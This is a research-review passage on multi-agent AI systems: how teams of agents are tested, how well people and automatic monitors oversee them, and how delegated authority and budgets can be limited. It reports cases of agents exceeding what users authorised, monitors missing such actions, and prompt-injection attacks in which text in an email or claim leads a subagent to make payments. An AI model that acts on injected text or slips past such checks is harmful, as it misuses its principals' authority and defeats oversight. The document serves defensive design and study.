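Interaction can also correct mistakes. In another workflow that Ma and colleagues studied, agents passed on the details of a customer's discount request. Handoffs introduced incorrect information in 96 cases, and later steps caught it in 60 of them before it reached the customer.

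Newer models also work together better. Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based game in 12 hours. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because they avoided editing each other's files. Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also sharing files. All the games were still bad, including those from the groups that coordinated better.

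Models are also getting better at pooling information. In one test, Anthropic split the facts about a decision among four agents so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, whichever model it ran on. So the other models could clearly judge the evidence, and testing their agents alone would not have revealed how poorly they did in groups.

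The largest advantage for a team came in a search for software flaws. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, built tools and began to specialise. Together they found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for separate agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

That comparison favours the team, which used 27 million tokens while the separate agents used 6.5 million. The separate agents were also restricted to the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The team missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. The task also suited a team unusually well, because an agent that missed a flaw did not harm the other agents' work.

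### Testing teams that exist for one task

Tests of whole teams find problems that tests of single agents miss, and they can help fix them. Ma and colleagues traced the failures in their five workflows, changed the controls around the agents and ran each workflow 20 more times. The original failures came back in only 3 of the 100 runs, although a new audit reported 30 other problems. This approach works for a design that a company keeps using, but a team that exists for one afternoon will finish its work before anyone can repair it.

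The company can instead test the software that creates the teams by having the orchestrator generate many teams for realistic tasks, running them all in a sandbox and counting how many fail. If none of n randomly drawn teams fails, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1%, it needs about 300 teams without a failure, which is 13,200 agents if each team has 44. The result holds only while the model, the orchestrator's instructions and the mix of tasks stay the same.

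Random sampling will rarely produce the situations that matter most, so the company also has to create them. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) recommends changing a team's members and structure, and deliberately introducing faults into single agents or their communication. In the refund case, testers could plant a false budget figure, give two contradictory instructions, or add an accepted cheat to the shared record.

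Some of these tests need only one live agent. Anthropic tested how well a model notices lies by giving it reports from four scripted colleagues, one of which was unreliable. When that source lied often, Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its decisions right, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. This kind of test examines only one member, but it measures how that member responds to others. Vaid similarly wants tests of new models to include other agents' graded work.

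In simple settings, responses of this kind may be enough to predict how a group will behave. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion as more of the group came to hold it. For three models, this relationship kept its general shape from 20 agents to 500, and larger groups were at least as prone to settle on a bad opinion. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studied a coordination game whose outcome could be calculated in advance once the group was large enough. Below that size, the effect of adding agents was uneven and differed between models. Most generated teams are small and give their members different jobs, so relying on these methods to predict their behaviour would be risky. Reid and colleagues still count multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in the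 research that safety controls depend on.

The last opportunity is a rehearsal with the actual team. Before the afternoon's work, the company could run the team on 30 of last year's claims with payments switched off and compare its decisions with the known answers. A fault that affects 5% of claims has about a 79% chance of showing up in a sample of that size, and the rule about receipts would probably be obvious immediately. The rehearsal would not reveal that two payment agents can both spend the same last $500, unless someone thought to leave only $500 in the test budget.

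## Can people review agents as fast as software creates them?

If each of the 1,200 refund claims takes 25 actions, such as opening a receipt, looking up an order or recording a decision, the agents take 30,000 actions in total. At 30 seconds per action, one person would need 250 hours to review them all. If the agents finish in four hours, the company would need 63 reviewers to keep up. The earlier estimate of 20 hours allowed one minute per claim, enough to check the decision but not how the agents reached it. Reid and colleagues count it as a failure of multi-agent systems when oversight reaches its capacity before people can intervene.

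### What a sample can find

The company could instead check 60 claims from start to finish, which takes 12.5 hours. Suppose 12 of the 1,200 claims contain serious but unrelated errors. Each faulty claim has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all 12 is about 0.95¹², or 54%. The company therefore has only a 46% chance of seeing at least one error. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to check about 265 claims, which takes 55 hours.

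An error copied to all 40 readers does more damage than unrelated errors, but it is much easier to find. If 5% of customers sent a card statement instead of a receipt, the readers' faulty rule produces 60 wrong refusals, and a sample of 60 claims has a 96% chance of including at least one. Once reviewers find the faulty rule, they can find all 60 refusals, whereas finding one of the 12 unrelated errors doesn't help them find the other 11.

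Sometimes a single reader gets all 30 of its claims wrong, perhaps because it misread its instructions at the start. A random sample of 60 claims would include none of that reader's claims about one time in five. Checking one claim from each reader would always include one of them, and it takes only 40 checks, or a little over eight hours.

These figures assume that a reviewer who looks at a faulty claim will recognise the fault.

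### How well people review

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 36 programmers, who each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the visible checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on the others.

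If a refund reviewer also recognised 39% of the faulty claims in the sample, the chance of catching at least one of the 12 unrelated errors would fall from 46% to 21%, and the chance of catching the shared error would fall from 96% to about 70%. Checking refunds is a different job from checking code, so the 39% figure is only illustrative.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful only briefly, if at all. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups are small, and overall, participants caught hidden defects at almost the same rate before and after an obvious failure.

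People do much worse when they approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. A refund reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action would review 50 actions in 25 minutes.

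The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Those who clicked fastest may also have reached the most prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the results, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Still, the true catch rate would have to be far higher than the measured 13.6% for approval prompts to look like a strong safeguard.

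Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study, which found that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users gave it more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. This could be a sensible change from approving every step to watching for trouble. The newsletter Latent Space reported from the same study that about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop, but that figure would include calls people approved without reading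 the prompt.

The most serious agent failures may also be the hardest to notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) derived 23 types of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents in *Babysitting AI Agents*, then asked 73 experienced users to rate some of them. Users generally expected the types they considered most severe to be the hardest to notice (a correlation of −0.61), but the survey did not test whether they would notice them. One of the severe types was an agent starting unnecessary subagents or giving them too much authority. It accounted for only 42 of 6,623 reported failures, which could mean that it is rare or that users seldom notice it.

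### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing agents weakens the abilities reviewers need. Agents produce more material than a person can follow, so people start approving by habit. Because the agents do the work, people also lose practice in the skills they need to judge it. If developers train their models on users' approvals, the models may learn to produce whatever a tired reviewer will accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

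The idea that automation erodes its operators' skills dates from 1983, when Bainbridge described it as one of the "ironies of automation". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares the remedy for this loss of skill to the rule that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and suggests asking whether the overseer could still do the job without the AI.

Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on studies of older automation and of chatbots, and they present the training loop as a risk rather than a measured effect. The results of Dissanayake and colleagues support one step of the argument. Beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern suggests that skill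 in the underlying work matters more than practice at delegating it. The refund company could maintain that skill by having its staff decide some claims each week without help. It could also compare their decisions with the agents' decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow as they happen. People are adapting, but not always in ways that help. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. To save time, some also treated passing tests as a guarantee of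 correct code, so they could miss defects that the tests didn't catch.

### What better displays can do

A full record of a run is often too long to be useful. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a team of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that log would take about half an hour. (Passi co-wrote this work and the two by Mitchell and Dhanorkar, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.)

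In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to design a better way for people to oversee agents. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an existing log of a web-browsing agent's steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, but only three participants noticed.

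The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished runs. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised those steps. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the tasks differed between the kinds of summary.

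In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared it with the log alone:

| Measure | Log alone | Log with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved some time, but the difference in accuracy is too small to mean much in a study of 12 people. The rise in misplaced confidence is more troubling. The researchers had marked a requirement as met whenever the agent recorded in its log that it was, so a green tick could repeat the agent's mistake. In the refund case, the line "assumed that card statements are not proof of purchase" would be very useful to a reviewer, but a tick beside "proof of purchase checked" could make a wrong refusal look sound.

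Displays for supervising several agents at once are at an earlier stage. *AgentGUI* (2026) made long-running agents easier to observe in a small user study, but its developers have not yet tested it with people steering many agents live. *ParallelPilot* (2026) helps developers coordinate several coding agents, and its designers also recommend teaching people how to set checkpoints and divide their attention. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Langer and Baum, 2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and concluded that interface design can support some aspects of oversight work but not others.

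### Where to spend limited attention

A company that can't review everything has to choose what to review. The times below are for the refund case and assume 30 seconds per action unless stated otherwise.

| What a person reviews | Time | What it may catch | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 250 hours | A visibly wrong action | Problems spread over several actions |
| The design, once | Perhaps an hour | The rule about receipts | Faults that appear only during the run |
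| The plan | Minutes | A misunderstood request | Departures from the plan |
| Every payment | Up to 10 hours | A wrong payment | Wrong refusals |
| A random sample of 60 claims | 12.5 hours | Errors that many claims share | Rare errors |
| Questions from the agents | Depends on the number | Doubts that the agents report | Confident mistakes |
| Actions that an AI reviewer blocks | About an hour, plus any real problems | Destructive or unauthorised actions | Bad decisions that look routine |

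#### Reading the design or the plan

Reading the design is the easiest way to find a shared fault, because one instruction controls all 40 readers. But it can't reveal every fault. The three-draft workflow that stopped refusing harmful requests had a readable design. No one seems to have directly measured how often people find a faulty instruction in a generated program. The closest figure is the 39% in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants were given written requirements and had only one short function to check.

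People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan is short and covers choices that users have opinions about. A rejection shows that the user paid attention, but it doesn't show that the decision was right, because users may reject good plans as a matter of taste.

Approving a plan also helps only if the agent follows it. In the Reddit posts that Mittal and colleagues analysed, 763 of the reported failures (11.5%) involved agents departing from the expected course, for example from an approved plan. Yet the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues tended to treat the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Software could prevent some of these departures by enforcing the most important steps, for example by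 running payments as a separate workflow.

#### Saving approval for steps that are hard to undo

Latent Space reported that only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's earlier study appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, the refund team would take 240 irreversible actions, which a person could review in two hours.

The refund team is a hard case because it may make up to 1,200 payments. Approving them all would take ten hours of repetitive work, the kind that Anthropic's testers did badly. The company could instead require approval only for payments above $500. With a total budget of $60,000, fewer than 120 payments can exceed that amount, so staff could spend five minutes on each in the same ten hours.

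Reviewing only irreversible actions would still miss the rule about receipts, because that rule causes refusals, and a refused claim never produces a payment to approve. This kind of review protects well against wrongful payments but does almost nothing to prevent wrongful refusals.

#### Sampling, and checking the reviewer

Reviewers learn most from a sample when they follow each claim from beginning to end. Passi and Singh describe a laboratory that asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent used one fly's data for the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then combining the averages. By chance, the result was close enough to pass the test. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had produced the number. Similarly, a refund reviewer who checks only the final decision could miss a claim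 that a reader approved for the wrong reason.

Reviewers can prevent mistakes only if they check the sample before the payments go out. A later check can still show what went wrong.

The company can also measure how much its reviewers miss by planting known errors in agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this, and would treat missed errors as a sign that a reviewer may need a break, a change of task or more training. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the company should expect many real ones to get through. Anthropic's study used dangerous prompts in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results for other purposes.

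#### Letting agents ask

Agents could direct people's attention by asking when they are unsure. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked such questions, especially when the agent combined them into one interruption. This suits a team of copies well. If 40 readers all have the same question about card statements, the orchestrator can collect their questions and a person can answer them all at once.

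But agents don't ask reliably. Mittal and colleagues found 276 reports of agents that took important steps without asking and 81 of agents that asked needlessly. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, agents stopped asking for clarification once they worked in a pipeline. And a reader whose instruction clearly requires a receipt has no reason to ask.

#### Using an AI reviewer

Automatic reviewers have the best measured results for blocking dangerous actions. In Anthropic's study, the check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%) and didn't get worse as sessions went on. The testers approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused 6 that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

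Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports worse results for an earlier version of the check, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

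The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, the refund team's 30,000 actions would include about 120 mistaken blocks, few enough for a person to review. But most wouldn't reach a person, because Claude Code first lets the agent try a safer approach. It escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In a team of agents, the check also must not treat an orchestrator's instruction as a request from the user. Anthropic's system therefore reviews the instruction when one agent passes work to another, and reviews the subagent's actions before it returns its results.

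Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

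This kind of check looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, and refusing a claim is neither. The refund company would need another AI reviewer that has been given the company's policy. Vaid's experiments showed that even a strict reviewer may not stop bad behaviour from spreading. AI monitors would be more useful to the human overseer if they could find important choices that the agent never mentioned and point to evidence that a person can check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether they can do this.

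### Is the person in the loop only nominal?

There is a strong case that human oversight is nominal when people approve individual actions. Nobody can read 30,000 actions in an afternoon, most testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and their approval added almost nothing to an automatic check. Passi and Singh point out that companies often offer pause buttons and confirmation prompts without giving users enough knowledge or a clear enough view of the system to use them well.

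Supporters of well-placed review can accept all of this, because they want people to make fewer decisions, with more time and better evidence. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, a researcher checked another analysis with one graph of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn as the fly walks. If they don't, there was a mistake earlier in the analysis. He could check this in moments because he knew what walking looks like. But the graph would still look plausible if every label were shifted by a single frame of video.

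The refund company can use its refusal rate as a similar signal. If it refused 10% of claims last year and the readers refuse 15% this year, someone should find out why before any customer receives a letter. That comparison takes a minute and would probably reveal the rule about receipts.

The company could combine this with an hour reading the design, eight hours checking one claim from each reader and ten hours approving large payments, for a total of about 19 hours instead of 250. No study has tested such a combination on a team that software created, but the evidence suggests that people can do each part tolerably well. The combination would probably catch a fault that all the readers share, or one reader that gets everything wrong. However, a sample of 40 claims has only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the 12 unrelated errors, and even a perfect reviewer can't catch errors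 outside the sample. The company would have to rely on customers to report most of those errors, so it needs an appeals process that sends disputed refusals to a person who can still decide a claim without the agents.

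## How can authority be limited when one agent passes work to another?

People can review only a fraction of what a large team of agents does, so much of the protection has to come from limits that software enforces. For example, a payment service can reject every refund above $500 without anyone watching. Such limits are fairly easy to set for a single agent. But when that agent starts others, it has to pass on some of its authority, and something has to stop the new agents from getting more authority than the company intended.

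### What an ordinary credential leaves out

To issue a refund, a payment agent presents a credential to the payment service. The simplest kind is an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who holds it. The service can check that the key is valid, but not which agent is using it, for whom, or for what task.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 89 sources, found that more elaborate credentials provide only part of this. A workload identity proves which program is running. An OAuth token, which lets an app act on a user's account, lists permitted types of action, but a permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or purpose. A sign-in credential shows who the user is, but not whether they approved a particular action. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already let companies restrict which categories of tool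 an agent can use on their cloud platforms, but the agent's credential still doesn't include the user's task or the limits the user set.

The missing information matters most when an outsider can influence what an agent reads. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the original task only involved reading, and the subagent makes the payment with a valid credential. Nothing the payment service receives shows that the request came from the email. Security researchers call this a confused deputy: a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. In the refund case, any customer could write such text in a claim.

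### Grants, delegation chains and attenuation

The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, in this case the refund company. The delegation chain runs from the principal through each agent that passed work on to the agent that acted. For a refund, it might run from the company to the orchestrator to a payment agent. Each agent has its own grant of permissions and limits. A grant should have an end date because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a credential can remain valid after the task is finished.

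Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on only part of its own authority, never more than it has. If G₀ is what the principal allows, and G₁, G₂ and so on are the grants further down the chain, attenuation requires

Gₙ ⊆ … ⊆ G₂ ⊆ G₁ ⊆ G₀

For a list of permitted actions, the symbol ⊆ means everything on the child's list is also on the parent's. For a spending limit, it means the child's limit is no higher than the parent's. The relation is reversed for prohibitions, so the child keeps all of the parent's and may get more.

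The formula allows a child's grant to equal its parent's, so Claude Code's default is compatible with attenuation even though it gives a subagent most of the main conversation's tools. Protection comes from choosing smaller grants. For example, a claim reader that can read 30 claims and has no payment tool can't pay anyone, whatever a customer writes.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual framework from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. Under its proposal, agents could keep standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, an agent would receive permissions only when needed and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. Permissions would also cover specific operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, instead of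 whole tools.

Tomašev and colleagues add that some agents may need "meta-permissions", which determine what an agent may pass on to others. For example, an agent might be good at issuing refunds but bad at judging which other agents to trust with money. It could then have permission to make payments but not to pass that permission on, or it might need an outside verifier to approve the transfer. They describe what such a system should do, but they haven't built or tested one.

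### A scope that can only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns attenuation into something software can calculate. In this model, an agent's scope S has four parts: the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it must not perform. When one agent passes work to the next, the new agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and the scope for its role:

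S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

The overlap includes only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and any combination that either scope prohibits stays prohibited. Suppose the orchestrator may read claims and issue refunds, and the claim reader role allows reading claims and order records. The new claim reader can only read claims. It can't issue refunds because its role doesn't include them, and it can't read order records because its parent can't. Software outside the model calculates the overlap, so the orchestrator can't give the new agent more authority by describing its job broadly.

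Each agent also has a budget with six ceilings:

- the depth of the delegation chain
- the total "blast radius", a score for potential damage
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data
- the combination of actions across different domains
- the cost of computing

These ceilings cannot rise as work passes down the chain, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the child's ceiling. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent had a ceiling of two irreversible transfers, and the software stopped it from making a third.

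The blast-radius score shows how such a ceiling works. Each resource gets a score between 0 and 1. By default, 40% of it reflects how many people or systems an action could affect, 40% how hard the effect is to undo, and 20% how sensitive the data is. A customer's personal record, with values of 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, scores

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.72

An agent can reach a resource only if the resource's score fits within what remains of the agent's ceiling. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each handover, so if the orchestrator starts at 1, its subagents start at 0.7 and can't open the customer's record. That would be too strict for many claim readers, so the company would have to adjust the numbers.

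Muruaga proves that an agent can never reach a resource that its parent could not. This holds because the overlap can only remove resources and the remaining ceiling can only fall. An attacker who takes over a subagent is therefore confined to that subagent's grant. The proof has not been checked by computer, but the software behaved as expected in 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers.

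#### Forbidden combinations

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent that may read customers' bank details and may send email can leak the details without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's software keeps a history of the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination.

Muruaga tested this by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's run after its first legitimate step, so the results didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, attacks that tried to send out data or money succeeded 75–100% of the time without protection and never with it. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the software blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list of forbidden combinations, 39.9% of those attacks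 succeeded, so the protection depends on the list being complete.

Even if 44 agents act at once, the software has to check their actions one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each carry out half of a forbidden combination at the same moment. The history also covers only one session, so the software let through a test attack that was split across two sessions. A system that gave every subagent a separate session would have the same weakness.

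### Four agents, one budget

Attenuation limits each child's authority to that of its parent, but it doesn't limit the children's combined authority. Suppose the orchestrator has the full $60,000 for refunds and starts four payment agents, each with a limit of $60,000. Every delegation chain obeys the rule because no child has a higher limit than its parent, but together the four agents could spend $240,000.

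Muruaga's proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one chain at a time. None of the six ceilings limits spending, but one that did so under the same rules would leave the same gap. Each child's total would start at what its parent had already spent, which is zero for all four agents if they start together. A system could make them share one running total, but the proof doesn't require it.

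The problem arises because money behaves differently from most permissions. If 40 agents receive permission to read the refund policy, the team can still read only the refund policy. If four agents each receive a copy of a budget, the team can spend four times as much. A budget B therefore needs a rule about the sum of the children's limits:

L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄ + (what the parent keeps) ≤ B

One way to enforce this is to reserve each child's share from the parent's balance. The first payment agent gets $15,000, which leaves the orchestrator with $45,000. After the fourth, nothing is left, so the software will not start a fifth agent with any money.

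*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a way to limit spending by agents that pay from cryptocurrency wallets. The AESP software accepts a subagent's spending limits only if it can reserve them from the parent's remaining budget. It also deducts the subagent's payments from the parent's budget, so the agent at the top and all its descendants together can't spend more than that agent's limit.

AESP also checks the balance and reserves the money for each payment before handling any other request, so two payment agents can't both spend the same last $500. This works only if agents have no other route to the wallet. The check also limits only the total, so an attacker could still spend the rest of a daily budget within seconds. AESP doesn't convert between currencies, so limits in different currencies don't add up to one overall limit.

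With fixed shares, one agent can run out of money while the team as a whole is within budget, as when one payment agent's claims come to $17,000 and another's to $13,000. The orchestrator could instead start each agent with $12,000 and keep $12,000 for those that need more. In AESP, though, a person has to confirm any increase in a spending limit with a fingerprint or face scan, so topping up an agent takes someone's time.

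### Checks when an agent is created

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe software from Amazon for running agents that create other agents and write their own tools. They assume that an attacker's text has already succeeded and that the model will do whatever the text asks, so none of the limits can depend on the model's cooperation. When an agent asks to create a child, L3M makes these checks:

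- It looks up the parent's grant in a ledger, without relying on the parent's account of it.
- It compares the requested grant with the parent's. If the request is wider, L3M refuses it instead of trimming it to fit.
- It checks whether the parent may create agents at all. This permission has three levels: no children, only children that end when the call that started them returns, or lasting children.
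- It lends the child part of the parent's "fuel", and refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left. Unused fuel returns to the parent when the child ends.

An agent can issue grants to its children but never to itself, and no agent can rewrite a grant from a person. Fuel counts calls to a model and follows the same reservation rule as the refund shares. It would limit how long the refund team could keep working, but the $60,000 would need a separate budget.

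The same approach applies to tools that agents write. A new program has to declare what access it needs, and L3M gives it only access that the agent that wrote it already has. A program that creates subagents goes through the same checks. A claim reader without payment access therefore can't gain that access by writing a payment tool.

AESP requires the owner to approve every new subagent with a signature, which would mean 44 signatures for the refund team. L3M requires none, because each subagent stays within limits that a person has already set. L3M's approach is much more practical for software that creates dozens of agents, but the person approves only the outer limits, not how the orchestrator divides them.

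#### What the proofs cover

L3M is written in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also prove theorems about their code. If a later change breaks a proof, the software won't build. Eisenach and colleagues prove that a child agent's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child is created, and that no agent can grant authority to itself.

The paper also proves that every descendant of the top agent stays within that agent's grant plus each ancestor's own files and mail. The grant alone is not the limit, because even a direct child receives access to its parent's own work files, which the parent's written grant doesn't list. The limit no longer applies once a person issues a new grant by hand.

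The budget theorem shows that, for one batch of loans, the children's limits plus what the parent has left don't exceed the parent's original limit. This is the inequality from the refund example. Eisenach and colleagues haven't yet extended the theorem to all the loans and repayments in a full run.

These results assume that other software works correctly, including Lean, the Linux operating system, a few small C files and the programs that L3M calls. Each theorem covers one check, and only argument and testing support the claim that the checks together make the system secure. If a person grants an agent an unrestricted command line, the security argument does not cover that agent. The theorems still give much better assurance than a written policy, because they apply to the code that runs.

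### Permissions don't capture intent

The faulty rule about receipts doesn't violate any permission, because the claim reader is allowed to reject claims. A payment agent that is allowed to pay up to $500 can still pay $500 to the wrong customer. Muruaga's software failed to stop 60.4% of the 510 InjecAgent attacks that aimed at direct harm, because the harmful step was a single action that the agent was allowed to take.

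Limiting authority is difficult partly because people describe tasks in ordinary language. Surapani and colleagues note that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but doesn't specify which records, recipients and actions it covers. The instruction has to be turned into precise limits, and in a generated team this is often done by the orchestrator, which is part of the software those limits are supposed to restrain.

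Long delegation chains can make misunderstandings worse. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from research on human organisations, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. Current models tend to comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass from agent to agent without any of them questioning it. They propose building agents that challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person, but this is hard to rely on because agents don't reliably ask for clarification.

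Declaring the task in advance works better. In Muruaga's design, whoever starts the session can list the resources and actions that the task requires, and the model can't change the list. In the AgentDojo tests, this cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of manipulative ones, such as adding a false calendar entry, from 90.5% to 12.1%. Eighteen attacks still succeeded, 14 of them because they used the same type of action as the legitimate task, which the list permitted.

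Another approach is to restrict what one agent can communicate to another. Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that reads an untrusted web page but has no access to files or the network. A program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as the agent's answer. The page can influence which answer the agent gives, but it can't pass any other instruction to the program. Each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information.

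This would suit the refund team. A claim reader would return only "approve", "reject" or "unclear", and ordinary code would take the amount and the account from the order record. A dishonest customer might still get a refund by adding instructions to the claim, but couldn't change the amount or redirect the money. The arrangement wouldn't fix the rule about receipts.

### Narrow grants can get in the way

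An agent with too little authority may fail at legitimate work. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack. The share of tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving those actions. On the banking tasks, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them.

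Restrictions reduced agents' performance more in the tests of L3M. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. With a command line in an isolated environment, the agents solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. With only tools whose effects L3M could undo or whose reach a person had limited in advance, they solved 27.0%. The researchers conclude that the restricted tools are enough for about two thirds of the work. The number of successful attempts fell further, from 34 to 18, so the restricted agents were also less reliable. Claude Code without permission checks solved 59.5%, but L3M's limits probably account for only part of that gap, because L3M is a first version that nobody has tuned for performance.

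Narrow grants can also lead to more approval requests. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who face too many requests may give broad, lasting permissions to stop the requests. A company that starts with very narrow grants could therefore end up with wider ones than if it had chosen moderate limits. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in half an hour to wear the owner down, and leaves protection against this to future work. The worry is realistic, since testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many prompts.

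The usual approach is to match the checks to the risk of each action. Surapani and colleagues suggest narrow permissions and a log for low-risk reading, an automatic check by the service for medium-risk actions, and approval by a person for payments, deletions and other high-risk steps. The refund company, for example, could have software check small payments against the order record and have staff approve only the large ones.

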